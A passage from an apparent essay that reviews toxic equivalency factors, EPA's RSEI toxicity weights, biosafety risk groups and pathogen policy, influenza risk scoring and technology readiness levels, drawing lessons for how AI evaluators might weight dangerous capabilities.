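Impurities caused some of the variation. PCB 126 has a factor of 0.1 and PCB 77 a factor of 0.0001, so a sample of PCB 77 that contains 1% PCB 126 would appear about 11 times as toxic as pure PCB 77. For one group of weak PCBs, the measurements spanned four to five orders of magnitude. The panel suspected contamination and gave them all the same low factor, 0.00003.

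The WHO panel of October 2022 used a different method, which Ring (2024) describes in *A multi-tiered hierarchical Bayesian approach to derive toxic equivalency factors (TEFs)*. Researchers had doubled the database to 1,269 measurements. Experts had earlier graded the quality of the studies without explicit criteria, and the researchers trained a machine-learning model to predict those grades from features such as the number of doses and whether the study used live animals. They then fitted dose-response curves and combined them statistically, giving better studies more weight, to produce a best estimate and an error range for each compound. The method still relies on expert judgment of study quality but applies it consistently.

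The panel adopted the estimates for everything except the group of weak PCBs, and it stopped rounding to half-order steps. DeVito, Bokkers and colleagues, in *The 2022 world health organization reevaluation of human and mammalian toxic equivalency*, published the results. Eurofins' *WHO reassessment of toxicity ratios of toxic PCDD/F and DL-PCB congeners*, from a company that tests food, lists the old and new factors. The third column here applies the 2005 panel's rule for uncertainty:

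| Compound | 2005 factor | Range if wrong by one step | 2022 factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCB 77 | 0.0001 | 0.00003 to 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| PCB 81 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 0.006 |
| PCB 126 | 0.1 | 0.03 to 0.3 | 0.05 |
| PCB 169 | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.005 |

Two of the four new factors fall outside the range. The factor for PCB 81 rose twentyfold, and the 2005 panel had warned that it had little confidence in the data on that compound. So even specialists with hundreds of measurements can understate the error in a weight, though the panel had called one step the minimum error.

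A new set of weights also changes the unit of the total. According to EFSA's *PLS*, a plain-language summary from the European Food Safety Authority, the 2022 factors reduce Europeans' estimated intake by 27% to 35%, although the food is the same. In 2026 the authority lowered its safe weekly intake from 2 picograms per kilogram of body weight, measured with the 2005 factors, to 0.6, measured with the new ones. A person at the old limit would now have an estimated intake of about 1.3 to 1.5, more than twice the new limit. Anyone who compared the new total with the old limit would wrongly conclude that this person had become safer. European law therefore names the set of factors to use with its food limits, which was still the 2005 set when Eurofins described the change.

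Most of the evidence still comes from rodents. Van den Berg and colleagues cite experiments in which PCB 126 was 10 to 100 times less potent in human cells than its factor implies, at least for one kind of effect. EFSA has asked for factors that are more relevant to humans.

### Weights for unrelated chemicals

American factories must report how much of more than 800 chemicals and chemical categories they release or otherwise manage as waste. Adding up the pounds would treat them all as equally toxic, so EPA developed the Risk-Screening Environmental Indicators (RSEI), a model that weights each chemical by its long-term toxicity. EPA (2024) gives four formulas, for two kinds of harm and two routes into the body:

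| Harm | Swallowed | Inhaled |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | Slope factor ÷ 0.000001 | Unit risk ÷ 0.00000028 |
| Other harm | 1 ÷ reference dose | 3.5 ÷ reference concentration |

The slope factor is the extra lifetime risk of cancer from swallowing one milligram per kilogram of body weight every day. The reference dose is a daily dose that is unlikely to harm anyone over a lifetime. The unit risk and the reference concentration are the equivalent measures for inhaled chemicals. A chemical with a slope factor of 0.1 gets a weight of 100,000, and one with a reference dose of 0.01 milligrams gets a weight of 100. If a chemical causes both cancer and other harm, EPA uses the higher weight.

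These formulas determine how cancer risk is weighed against other harms. A dose that causes a one-in-a-million risk of cancer, multiplied by the cancer weight, gives 1, as does the reference dose multiplied by the non-cancer weight. EPA thus counts the two as equally bad, and it describes the starting points for both scales as arbitrary. Its programmes commonly work with cancer risks from one in a million to one in 10,000. If EPA had matched the reference dose to a risk of one in 10,000, every cancer weight would be 100 times smaller relative to the non-cancer weights.

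The weights leave out severity. EPA weights each chemical by the effect that appears at the lowest dose, so damage to the liver counts the same as damage to the nerves. It considered adding a weight for severity but decided that this would be too subjective. It also considered a weight for the number of effects, but decided that this would favour poorly studied chemicals. An evaluator of AI skills couldn't avoid subjective judgments of severity so easily, because differences in severity are a main reason for having danger weights.

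EPA adjusts for weak evidence by dividing the cancer weight by 10 if a chemical is only a possible carcinogen, though it says the size of this factor is arbitrary too. It treats known and probable carcinogens the same, partly so that totals don't jump whenever a chemical moves between those groups. EPA's weights are closer to an expected-harm calculation than IARC's groups are, since they combine potency with the strength of the evidence.

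From the weights, EPA calculates two main results:

Hazard = pounds released × toxicity weight

Score = estimated dose × toxicity weight × number of people exposed

To estimate the dose, EPA models how the chemical spreads through air or water and uses census data to find who lives nearby. The two results can rank factories differently. In this invented example, each pound released gives every resident the same dose:

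| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Pounds released | 1,000 | 10 |
| Toxicity weight | 100 | 20,000 |
| Hazard | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Dose per resident, in mg/kg per day | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Residents | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Score | 50,000 | 10,000 |

Plant B releases the greater hazard, but Plant A has a score five times as high because more people live near it. A plant's score can also rise without any change in its releases if the local population grows. In the same way, an AI model could become a greater risk as more people use it, even if its test results stay the same.

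EPA designed the scores so they can be added across chemicals, factories and counties, and so a score ten times as high suggests ten times the potential impact. It warns that they don't predict cases of illness and should only be a starting point for investigation. Chemicals without toxicity data score zero, a more lenient rule than the GHS one for untested ingredients. EPA says the chemicals with weights account for 99% of the reported quantity, but the scores could still miss a significant danger if the remaining 1% contains something very toxic.

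### A few heavy weights dominate

The RSEI weights run from about 0.02 to 1.4 billion, so one gram of the most toxic chemical counts as much as 70,000 tonnes of the least toxic. With such a wide range, one factory's mistake can distort a national total, and EPA reports that some factories' errors have been large enough to overwhelm the results for a whole year. When an error is clear, EPA keeps the reported quantity in its data but sets the hazard and the score to zero.

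Even when the weights span a much narrower range, a few compounds can make up most of the total. In the three-compound dioxin sample, the factors differ only tenfold, but TCDD and 2,3,4,7,8-PeCDF account for 90% of the weighted total. PCB 126 makes up a third of the sample but less than a tenth of that total.

A weighted sum should behave this way if some items are far more dangerous than others, but errors in the heaviest items then matter most. Suppose an AI test has 97 tasks with a weight of 1 and three with a weight of 1,000. The three heavy tasks account for 97% of the maximum score. If the evaluator runs each task ten times, one lucky success on a heavy task adds 100 points, more than a perfect record on all 97 light tasks. The evaluator would do better to run the heavy tasks hundreds of times and the light ones only a few times.

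### Ethylene oxide and the effect of one revised weight

Hospitals depend on ethylene oxide gas to sterilise medical equipment. In December 2016 EPA published a new assessment of the gas's cancer risk, with a unit risk about 50 times the old one. The gas's cancer weight is proportional to its unit risk, so the weight rises by the same factor.

The effect on a place depends on how much of its total came from ethylene oxide before. If the share was p, the new share is 50p ÷ (50p + 1 − p), provided that nothing else changes:

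| Share of the total before | Share after |
|---|---|
| 1% | 34% |
| 2% | 51% |
| 10% | 85% |

The revision also changes how factories rank. A sterilisation plant with a score of 10, all from ethylene oxide, would have ranked below a chemical plant with a score of 100 from other substances. After the revision, the sterilisation plant would score 500 and rank higher, even though it released no more gas than before.

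*EPN Comments on EtO NESHAP Reconsideration* (2026), by the Environmental Protection Network, a group of former EPA staff, recounts that EPA reviewed commercial sterilisation plants in 2006 and found their risks adequately controlled. EPA later found higher risks when it used the new estimate.

People still dispute the new value. One large study of workers at sterilisation plants found increases in certain cancers, but other studies, including one of more heavily exposed chemical workers, did not consistently find them. Texas derived its own risk value, and EPA (2022) reconsidered whether to use that value or EPA's own for a group of chemical plants. EPA relied on its own value in a 2024 rule for sterilisation plants, which EOSA (2026), the sterilisation industry's association, argues was a legal error.

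Whenever EPA updates the model, it recalculates every year's results back to 1988 so that years remain comparable. If it applied a new weight only to new releases, the revision could look like a sudden rise in pollution. AI evaluators could also recalculate past scores if they kept the success rate for every task and not just the weighted total.

### When a weighted sum of AI tasks has a meaning

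The two chemical schemes suggest four conditions for a meaningful total, and a typical set of AI tasks would fully meet none of them.

All the weights must use the same unit. For dioxins, the unit is toxicity relative to TCDD. For AI tasks, it could be the expected money lost or the expected deaths at a given success rate. A set of fraud tasks could plausibly use money. A set that also covers bioweapons would need an exchange rate between money and deaths, and whoever chose that rate would influence the total as much as EPA does through its rate between cancer and other harm. Chen and colleagues' weights of 4, 2 and 1 have no such unit.

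Dioxins act through the same receptor, so one factor can represent many kinds of harm at many doses. The chemicals in RSEI don't share a mechanism, so RSEI instead assumes that harm is proportional to dose. This can be misleading because 10,000 people who each take in a tenth of the reference dose add as much to the total as 100 people who each take in ten times that dose, even though the first group is probably safe and the second may not be.

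The total D is similarly based on the assumption that doubling a model's success rate doubles the harm, which is doubtful for AI. If an attacker can retry with little effort and see when an attempt has worked, a model that succeeds 10% of the time is almost as useful as one that always succeeds, since 50 independent attempts give a 99.5% chance of at least one success. For a crime in which the first failure alerts the police, the model that always succeeds is far more useful. The curve relating harm to success rate therefore has a different shape for each kind of task, and no single weight can correct for that.

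Adding up weighted task scores can count the same skill more than once, because AI tasks can overlap in a way that grams of different dioxins do not. An evaluator who replaces one phishing task with ten similar ones, each with the original weight, makes phishing count ten times as much. Toxicologists faced a related problem in their database of potency measurements. When a study had measured the same biological response several times, they kept only the most representative result. Evaluators could likewise group similar tasks and give each group one weight.

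Without records of harm, AI evaluators would have to base most weights on expert judgment. The 2005 dioxin panel showed that experts can still state how wrong their weights might be. Suppose one model gets 300 points from a hacking task and another gets 200 from a biology task. If either weight could be wrong by a factor of three, it is uncertain which model should rank higher. But if both models get their points from the same task, an error in its weight changes both totals by the same factor and their order stays the same.

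A narrow set of tasks, such as different ways of defrauding bank customers, could come reasonably close to meeting these conditions, but a set that covers every kind of danger could not. The broader set would be at best a screening tool like RSEI, and its weights would be based on much weaker data than RSEI's.

### Skills that are dangerous only in combination

Adding weighted scores fails most clearly when an attack has several necessary steps. Suppose an attacker must find a flaw, write code to exploit it and avoid detection, and each skill has a weight of 10. One model always succeeds at the first two steps and always fails at the third. Another succeeds at each step 60% of the time.

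| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Success rates | 100%, 100%, 0% | 60%, 60%, 60% |
| Weighted sum | 20 | 18 |
| Chance of completing the attack alone | 0% | 21.6% |

The first model has the higher sum, but only the second can carry out the attack. If the three steps succeed or fail independently, the chance of completing the attack is the product of their success rates, which is zero if any step is impossible.

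The answer changes again if a person helps. A criminal who can avoid detection half the time would have a 50% chance of success with the first model. With the second model, the criminal would leave all three steps to it and have a 21.6% chance. The danger of a skill therefore depends on what the model's user can already do, so a fixed weight for each skill can't be right for every user.

Evaluators could add a further weight for each dangerous combination of tasks, but 100 tasks form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, which is too many to weight. It would be more practical to choose a limited number of realistic attacks, test each from start to finish, and weight the completed attack. To avoid counting the same danger twice, the separate steps would then need either no weight of their own or a small one for the help they give to someone who can do the rest.

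## Biosafety risk groups and the limits of lists

Microbiologists assign microbes to the four risk groups by judgment, because no single measurement captures how dangerous a microbe is. *Request for Comment* (2026), a draft of new safety rules from the US National Institutes of Health, lists the main criteria. Experts consider how ill a microbe makes people, how many patients die, how it spreads and how small a dose can infect. They also consider whether people are already immune, whether a vaccine or treatment exists, and how much an outbreak would strain hospitals.

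The usual American definitions are roughly these:

| Risk group | Disease in healthy adults | Prevention or treatment | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Not needed | Harmless laboratory strains of *E. coli* |
| 2 | Rarely serious | Often available | *Salmonella* |
| 3 | Serious or fatal | Sometimes available | The tuberculosis bacterium |
| 4 | Serious or fatal | Usually unavailable | Ebola virus |

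The groups rate hazard, not expected harm. Seasonal influenza is in group 2, yet WHO estimates that it kills 290,000 to 650,000 people a year, while Ebola, in group 4, killed roughly 15,000 people between its discovery in 1976 and 2025. The groups can also lag behind medicine. In 2019 American regulators approved a vaccine against the species behind most Ebola outbreaks, and they approved treatments in 2020, but the virus is still in group 4.

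### From risk group to laboratory precautions

Biosafety levels describe a laboratory's precautions, not the microbe. They range from level 1, an open bench with basic hygiene, to level 4, an isolated area where staff wear sealed suits or work through sealed cabinets. Anthropic named its AI Safety Levels after them.

Both scales grew out of American rules from the 1970s. In 1974 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a classification of microbes by hazard, which introduced the idea of using stricter precautions for more dangerous microbes. In 1976 NIH issued guidelines for research on recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different sources) that described four levels of physical containment. WHO spread a similar scheme to other countries through its *Laboratory Biosafety Manual*, first published in 1983.

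WHO uses COVID-19 as an example of why precautions should depend on the task as well as the microbe. The European Union put the virus that causes it in risk group 3 in June 2020, so laboratories that grow the virus must work at level 3. Laboratories that only test patients' samples may work at level 2, and millions of people have tested themselves at home. Growing the virus produces far more of it than a swab contains, so an accident could expose someone to a much larger dose.

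NIH requires researchers to assess a microbe that is missing from the list by its known properties and its relation to listed microbes, rather than automatically placing it in group 1. This is stricter than EPA's rule for industrial chemicals, under which a chemical without toxicity data scores zero.

### Different groups for the same microbe

Countries keep their own lists, and these sometimes disagree:

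| Microbe | Group in the NIH guidelines | Group in the European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis B virus | 2 | 3 |
| *Plasmodium falciparum*, the deadliest malaria parasite | 2 | 3 |
| Herpes B virus, which people can catch from monkeys | 4 | 3 |

The practical differences are smaller than the differences in risk group number. The European list marks hepatitis B and the malaria parasite as posing a limited risk to workers because they don't normally spread through the air, and it lets laboratories relax some precautions for them.

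Some disagreement between lists is reasonable. In its 2004 manual, WHO told countries to draw up their own because immunity, treatment and the animals that carry a disease vary from place to place. An escaped malaria parasite is a smaller threat in a country without the mosquitoes that spread it. The danger of an AI skill can vary in the same way. A model that writes convincing scam messages will do less harm where banks delay suspicious payments.

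### WHO's change of approach in 2020

The fourth edition of WHO's laboratory biosafety manual dropped both risk groups for microbes and biosafety levels for laboratories, according to *The 4th edition of the WHO Laboratory Biosafety Manual has been published* (2021), a notice from UAB, a university in Barcelona. Risk depends on the procedure, the amount of live microbe and the skill of the staff as well as the microbe's group, but many people assumed that a group 3 microbe always needs a level 3 laboratory. That assumption could make a laboratory pay for precautions it didn't need, or give it false confidence when an unusual procedure made a familiar microbe more dangerous.

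WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual, 4th edition* instead asks laboratories to match precautions to the actual risk in each case. WHO argues that this makes better use of limited money, which matters most to laboratories in poorer countries. The manual still has three tiers of precautions, but a laboratory chooses among them by rating the likelihood and consequences of an accident in its own work and looking up the result in a risk matrix. This method takes circumstances into account more than a list does, but it has the faults that Cox found in risk matrices.

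The case for keeping the groups is mostly practical. A small laboratory can look up a microbe's group without hiring a specialist, and an inspector can check the answer. The groups also make it harder for researchers to argue for cheaper precautions. WHO itself accepts that the groups may be a logical starting point.

NIH has kept the risk groups for now. It began to overhaul its safety rules in September 2025 to help oversight keep up with fast-changing science (NIH, 2025). The current guidelines cover only research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, while the August 2026 draft would also cover natural microbes that cause human disease. Under the draft, a single member of a safety committee could approve work on a natural group 2 microbe, but work on groups 3 and 4 would need the full committee's approval. According to NIH's comparison (2026), committees currently need NIH's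 approval to lower the precautions for any project. Under the draft, they would need it only for groups 3 and 4, and only if NIH had not already approved similar work.

The draft also requests public comment on whether risk groups are still a useful baseline, especially for genetically modified microbes. The comment period closed on 19 October 2026, and NIH (2026) scheduled the final policy for autumn 2026.

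### Why names are a poor guide to danger

Scientists can make a microbe more or less dangerous without changing its name. A weakened vaccine strain belongs to the same species as the strain that causes the disease, and an altered strain may be more dangerous than its parent. Companies can make DNA to order, so a person may be able to obtain a microbe without starting from a sample.

These problems worried the American officials who run the Select Agent list, which names microbes and toxins that people may possess only under strict controls. The National Research Council's *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010) concluded that the government could not replace the names with predictions from genetic sequences. Whether a microbe causes disease or spreads easily depends on its host and surroundings as well as its genes, and many species include both harmful and harmless strains.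 The council's committee thought that reliable prediction might be decades away, or more than a century. That forecast predates today's AI models of proteins and genomes, so its timescale may be too long.

The National Research Council committee thought that computers could sort a new sequence into a family of known ones. A microbe's name alone doesn't specify how similar a sequence must be to count as that microbe, or how much of the microbe must be present. Sorting sequences this way would help settle both questions, and the committee recommended defining these boundaries clearly. It also described a "yellow flag" system for worrying sequences that are not on the list, but did not recommend it because it had not studied the costs.

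It also warned that a good method for predicting danger would help people design dangerous microbes. A public danger scale for AI skills poses a similar but smaller risk, because its highest weights would show criminals which skills to look for.

Under NIH's draft, researchers assess an altered microbe by starting from its parent's risk group and then considering what the change does. For an organism assembled from several sources, they must consider the highest risk group among the sources, what each sequence does, and whether the combination could be worse than any of its parts. NIH tells them to assume at first that every sequence will work as it did in its original host. Similarly, AI evaluators could start a modified model at the danger level of the model it came from, then test what the modification changed.

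### Defining risky research by its result

American policy has moved away from named microbes. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives microbes new or stronger abilities. Two months later NIH suspended funding for 40 projects. The magazine Reason (2025) reports that even critics of such research objected, because the projects included work on bacteria and fungi that posed minimal risk to the public.

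A new policy followed on 20 July 2026. It replaced the 2024 rules and three earlier frameworks, according to *HHS to stop funding ‘dangerous’ life sciences research* in Becker's Hospital Review. HHS, the US health department, says the policy focuses on the potential consequences of research "rather than a limited list of pathogens".

The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) sets two conditions for calling research dangerous. The research must aim at, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

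- The microbe does more harm.
- It undermines immunity or a vaccine.
- It resists treatment or escapes detection.
- It survives or spreads better.
- It infects different hosts or tissues.
- People, animals or plants become more susceptible to it.
- An extinct or eradicated microbe exists again.

The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The government won't fund projects that meet both conditions. If it is only possible that a project will produce one of the outcomes, an independent board must first review it.

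This definition covers altered and invented microbes that no list could name, but it requires researchers to predict before an experiment what it could produce and how bad that would be for society. The policy gives no figure for "significant". It also requires researchers to classify their own proposals, which gives them a reason to report a low risk. To counter this, the board may audit up to a quarter of the proposals that researchers say raise no concern, and failure to report dangerous research can lead to a ban of up to five years on federal funding.

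SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that even some supporters of tighter rules fear the wording will cause confusion. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter oversight, says in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, that the policy could prove too loose or too strict. About half of the 40 suspended projects concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. So a rule based on outcomes can also cover too much if officials don't consider how large those outcomes would be.

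The timetable is unclear as well. The policy gives agencies 180 days to publish guidance, until mid-January 2027, but NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gives 120 days, until mid-November 2026. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) gave mid-November as the date the policy itself would take effect. Suspended projects must wait for the guidance.

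The ban doesn't cover purely computational research, including designing new microbes on a computer, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern. The policy applies once someone proposes to make the designed microbe. The White House is to set up a group to monitor developments involving both biology and AI.

### What records of laboratory infections show

One could test the risk groups against the harm that microbes in each group have done. Blacksell and colleagues (2024) collected reports of laboratory infections and escapes from 2000 to 2021. According to *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, they found 309 cases involving 51 pathogens, and eight of the cases were fatal. Procedural errors accounted for 69.3% of the cases. Of the escapes, 75% involved group 3 microbes, 18.8% group 2 and 6.6% group 4.

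The percentages roughly fit 12, 3 and 1 escapes out of 16, which is very few. They also can't show which group is most likely to escape, because nobody knows how much work laboratories do on each. If laboratories do 50 times as much work on group 3 microbes as on group 4, then 12 escapes from group 3 and one from group 4 would mean that group 4 microbes escape about four times as often for the same amount of work. If they do only five times as much work on group 3, then group 3 microbes escape more than twice as often as group 4 microbes.

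Even the number of laboratories is uncertain. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* counts 38 biosafety level 4 laboratories worldwide in 2010 and 2011. It estimates that there are thousands at level 3, including 1,362 in the United States in 2008, but no official world total exists.

The same paper's figures give a rough infection rate for American work on Select Agents. From 2004 to 2010, laboratories sent the CDC 639 reports of possible releases, of which 11 involved infections. Nobody died or infected anyone else. In 2010, 10,639 people had approval to work with these agents. If that number was typical of all seven years, there were about 1.5 infections a year for every 10,000 approved workers. But some of those workers may have handled the agents every day and others hardly ever.

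The number of infections is uncertain too. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* finds that every earlier list of accidents is incomplete, partly because they rely on laboratories to report their own mistakes. In many cases nobody learns how the person became infected, according to *A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific*.

Single cases can still reveal weaknesses that don't show up in a total. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* describes six escapes of the SARS virus: one from a level 3 laboratory in Singapore, one from a level 4 laboratory in Taipei and four from the same level 3 laboratory in Beijing. The person infected in Singapore was a student working on West Nile virus who didn't know the samples were contaminated with SARS virus. Investigators found poor records, faulty equipment and too little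 training. Assigning West Nile virus to the correct risk group could not have protected the student from this contamination.

NIH's draft would require institutions to publish all their incident reports and would create a national centre to study accidents and near misses. This should improve the count of accidents, but calculating an accident rate also requires knowing how much work was done.

Even a full count of laboratory infections wouldn't reliably test the risk groups, because a microbe's group influences the precautions taken against it. If group 4 microbes infect few laboratory workers, the reason may be the sealed suits the workers wear. Records of harm from AI will have the same problem once developers put stronger safeguards on the models they rate as most dangerous.

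### Scoring influenza viruses

CDC uses its Influenza Risk Assessment Tool (IRAT) to score influenza viruses that circulate in animals but not yet among people. Each virus gets one score for emergence, meaning how likely it is to start spreading steadily between people, and another for how badly it would affect public health if it did. Experts rate ten features of the virus from 1 to 10. For each score, CDC multiplies the average rating of each feature by a weight specific to that score and adds up the results.

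Trock, Burke and Cox (2015), in *Development of Framework for Assessing Influenza Virus Pandemic Risk*, explain where the weights come from. (This is a different Cox from the critic of risk matrices.) Experts ranked the ten features by importance for each question, and a formula turned the ranks into weights:

Wₖ = (1/K) × (1/k + 1/(k+1) + … + 1/K)

Here K is the number of features and k is a feature's rank. With ten features, the top one gets a weight of (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10) / 10 = 0.2929, and the last gets 0.01. These weights are the average of all sets of weights that keep the ranking and add up to 1.

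CDC's *Influenza Risk Assessment Tool (IRAT)* (2024) applies these weights to an H5N1 bird flu virus from a patient in Texas:

| Feature | Weight for emergence | Weight for impact | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human infections so far | 0.2929 | 0.1429 | 4.75 |
| Spread between laboratory animals | 0.1929 | 0.0336 | 7.00 |
| Ability to attach to human cells | 0.1429 | 0.0646 | 3.00 |
| Lack of immunity among people | 0.1096 | 0.1929 | 9.14 |
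| Infections in animals | 0.0846 | 0.0100 | 7.00 |
| Genetic warning signs | 0.0646 | 0.0479 | 6.50 |
| Poor match with existing vaccines | 0.0479 | 0.0846 | 4.71 |
| Geographical spread in animals | 0.0336 | 0.0211 | 6.17 |
| Severity of disease | 0.0211 | 0.2929 | 6.71 |
| Resistance to antiviral drugs | 0.0100 | 0.1096 | 3.40 |
| Weighted score | 5.79 | 6.12 | |

This is a simple way to get weights from people who can agree only on an order, and AI evaluators could easily copy it. But the formula makes human infections count 29 times as much as drug resistance, a ratio that the experts never gave and that depends on the number of features. WHO's version of the tool uses seven features for the same question, so human infections get a weight of 0.370 instead of 0.293.

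The designers wanted the features to be independent, so that the total wouldn't count anything twice. However, *Use of Influenza Risk Assessment Tool for Prepandemic Preparedness* (Burke and Trock, 2018) reports that spread between laboratory animals correlates with several other features. In April 2013, CDC had to score the new H7N9 bird flu before the animal experiments were finished. It assumed a 7 for animal spread, based on the related features, and also showed decision-makers the results for a 1 and a 10. The emergence score was 5.2 with a 1, 6.4 with a 7 and 7.0 with a 10. Reporting all three is more informative than reporting one score without disclosing the guess behind it.

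Adding up the feature scores also hides the effect of a single limiting feature. The Texas virus attaches poorly to the cells that human influenza viruses infect, which probably helps to stop it from spreading between people. If it lost that limitation completely and its rating rose from 3 to 10, its emergence score would rise by only one point, to 6.79, and stay in the Moderate band (4.0 to 7.9).

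Few viruses could score High on a weighted average of so many features, and none that CDC plotted in 2024 did. The highest score on either question was 7.5. Trock and colleagues warn that the numbers "may create a sense of precision that is unfounded".

### How the influenza scores have fared

CDC changes its scores as evidence comes in. In 2011 it gave an H3N2 virus from pigs an emergence score of 6.5, after 12 people had caught it. Another 309 people caught it in 2012, but the score fell to 6.1 because tests showed that many adults already had some immunity. CDC scored three related H5N1 viruses at 4.4 in 2022, 5.1 in 2023 and 5.8 in 2024, as the virus spread to more mammals. Two newer strains scored 5.59 and 5.21 in 2025, according to *US CDC* (2025), a repost of the agency's summary. All five scores were in the Moderate band, so the band alone would not have shown these changes.

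The accuracy of the scores is harder to judge. No influenza pandemic has begun since CDC started developing the tool in 2010, so there has been no outcome to test the emergence score against. CDC says the tool cannot predict the next pandemic and isn't meant to.

*Pandemic risk characterisation of zoonotic influenza A viruses* (Yamaji, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) summarises 11 assessments made with WHO's version. H7N9 had the highest likelihood score, 7.0 in 2016, and caused 767 confirmed human cases in its next wave. China then vaccinated its poultry, and only occasional cases have occurred since 2018. This drop doesn't show that the score was too high, because the vaccination may have prevented a pandemic.

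The group that includes the Texas virus had the lowest scores of all in June 2021, at 4.5 for likelihood and 4.2 for impact. The seven people known to have caught it had no symptoms. It then spread through birds in North and South America and reached American dairy cattle. The virus still spread poorly among people when CDC assessed it in 2025, so the low scores haven't been proved wrong, but they were a poor guide to how widely it would spread in animals.

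WHO's experts also scored a pig virus related to the one behind the 2009 pandemic, using only information from before that pandemic. The likelihood score was between 5.5 and 6.0. Yamaji and colleagues regard this as support for the method, but that score would place the virus only sixth or seventh out of 11. Its impact score was the second lowest, which may be fair because the 2009 pandemic was milder than many had feared. The experts also knew that the pandemic had happened, which could have influenced their scores. WHO's and CDC's tools gave similar results for six of the seven viruses that both had assessed, but the tools use much the same method and could share errors.

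Officials consider other factors besides the scores. When the US government chose an H5N1 strain for its vaccine stockpile, it picked one that scored 5.61 over two that scored 5.99 and 5.94. It also considered production deadlines and contracts, which was reasonable when the scores were so close.

### SpillOver and circular testing

Grange and colleagues (2021) built a broader ranking called SpillOver, which scores animal viruses on their potential to infect people and spread among them. It adds up 31 weighted factors about the virus, its animal hosts and their surroundings, for a score out of 155. *Detection of Alpha- and Betacoronaviruses in Miniopterus fuliginosus and Rousettus leschenaultii*, for example, reports new coronaviruses in Sri Lankan bats and gives the SpillOver scores of their closest known relatives. One relative scored 80 and ranked 14th of 887 viruses, while another scored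 72 and ranked 40th, so eight points made a difference of 26 places.

The top 12 viruses in the original ranking had all infected people already, and Grange and colleagues treated this as validation. Budeski and Lipsitch (2025), in *Focusing a viral risk ranking tool on prediction*, found that this validation was circular. Eight of the ranking's 31 factors depend on whether a virus has already infected people or spread widely among them, so known human viruses were bound to score well.

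They removed those eight factors and measured the chance that a randomly chosen human virus would still score higher than a randomly chosen non-human one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. That chance fell from 0.94 to 0.73. Nine new viruses entered the top ten, eight of them not known to have infected anyone. The virus that causes COVID-19 dropped from first place to seventh.

A score of 0.73 means that the remaining factors carry some information, but it still doesn't test prediction. Scientists study human viruses more closely than others and may therefore have found them in more animal species, which raises a virus's score. AI evaluators could make the same mistake as Grange and colleagues by setting danger weights from known incidents and then checking the weights against the same incidents.

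Budeski and Lipsitch suggest a fairer test, which is to reconstruct what scientists knew before past spillovers and check whether the viruses that later infected people would have scored high. Martinuz and Ceravolo ran this kind of test on software flaws, but it is much harder to reconstruct what scientists knew about viruses at the time.

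## Technology readiness levels as a measure of how soon a danger is real

Technology readiness levels (TRLs) measure maturity, not harm, so a vaccine and a nerve gas could both be at level 9, the highest. An evaluator could still give less weight to a dangerous skill that has worked only in a demonstration, because it will usually fail more often in the field. How much less depends on what a low level predicts.

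### The nine levels and their spread

Stan Sadin of NASA created the scale in the 1970s, and Bakke and Haskins (2018) write that NASA formalised it after years of testing. A 1989 paper by Sadin, Povinelli and Rosen described seven levels, and John Mankins set out the current nine in a 1995 NASA white paper. The middle column of this table summarises NASA's definitions, and the last column applies them to an invented example, an AI system that breaks into computer networks.

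| Level | NASA's definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles observed | Researchers notice that AI models can explain software flaws |
| 2 | Concept or application formulated | Someone proposes an automated attacker |
| 3 | Proof of concept | A model exploits one flaw in a toy program |
| 4 | Component works in the laboratory | The part that writes exploits works on a set of test programs |
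| 5 | Component works in a relevant environment | It works on copies of real software |
| 6 | Prototype works in a relevant environment | A complete system breaks into a realistic practice network |
| 7 | Prototype works in space | The system breaks into a company's real network, with permission |
| 8 | Finished system passes its flight tests | The finished tool passes trials on many kinds of network |
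| 9 | Finished system succeeds on real missions | People use the tool routinely |

The US Department of Defense has used the scale when buying weapons since the early 2000s, and the European Space Agency had adopted it by 2008. In 2010 the European Commission advised research projects to use the scale, and in 2014 it built the scale into Horizon 2020, its main funding programme. *Artificial Intelligence for Biology* (Ruiz Serra, Fortuna and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the European wording, in which level 7 requires a prototype that works in an "operational environment" instead of in space. Funders can therefore apply the scale to medicine or farming as well as to satellites.

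### Delays in spacecraft programmes

Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2007), in *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*, compared the starting levels of 28 NASA programmes with how late the programmes finished. A journal version followed in 2008. They defined slippage as:

Slippage = (final duration − planned duration) ÷ planned duration × 100%

The last column here comes from the curve that they fitted to the worst delay at each level:

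| TRL at the start | Average slippage | Worst slippage, from the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 78% | 209% |
| 5 | 57% | 118% |
| 6 | 20% | 67% |
| 7 | 19% | 38% |
| 8 | 7% | 21% |

At every level, at least one programme finished almost on time, so a five-year plan that started at level 4 could take anywhere from about five years to more than 15, with an average of about nine. A five-year plan that started at level 8 would take between five and six years. Delays were therefore much harder to predict for programmes that started at a low level.

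Dubos and colleagues were surprised that some programmes with immature technology had kept to their schedules. They suspect the managers had allowed extra time in the original plans, but they had no data to check this.

They describe the average delay with another curve:

Average slippage = 8.29 × e^(−0.56 × TRL)

According to this formula, each extra level cuts the average delay by about 43%. The curve accounts for 94% of the variation between five averages, each based on about six programmes, which is little evidence of how well a level predicts the delay of any single programme. The measured averages also fall unevenly, by 37 points between levels 5 and 6 but by one point between levels 6 and 7. With so few programmes, this could be due to chance.

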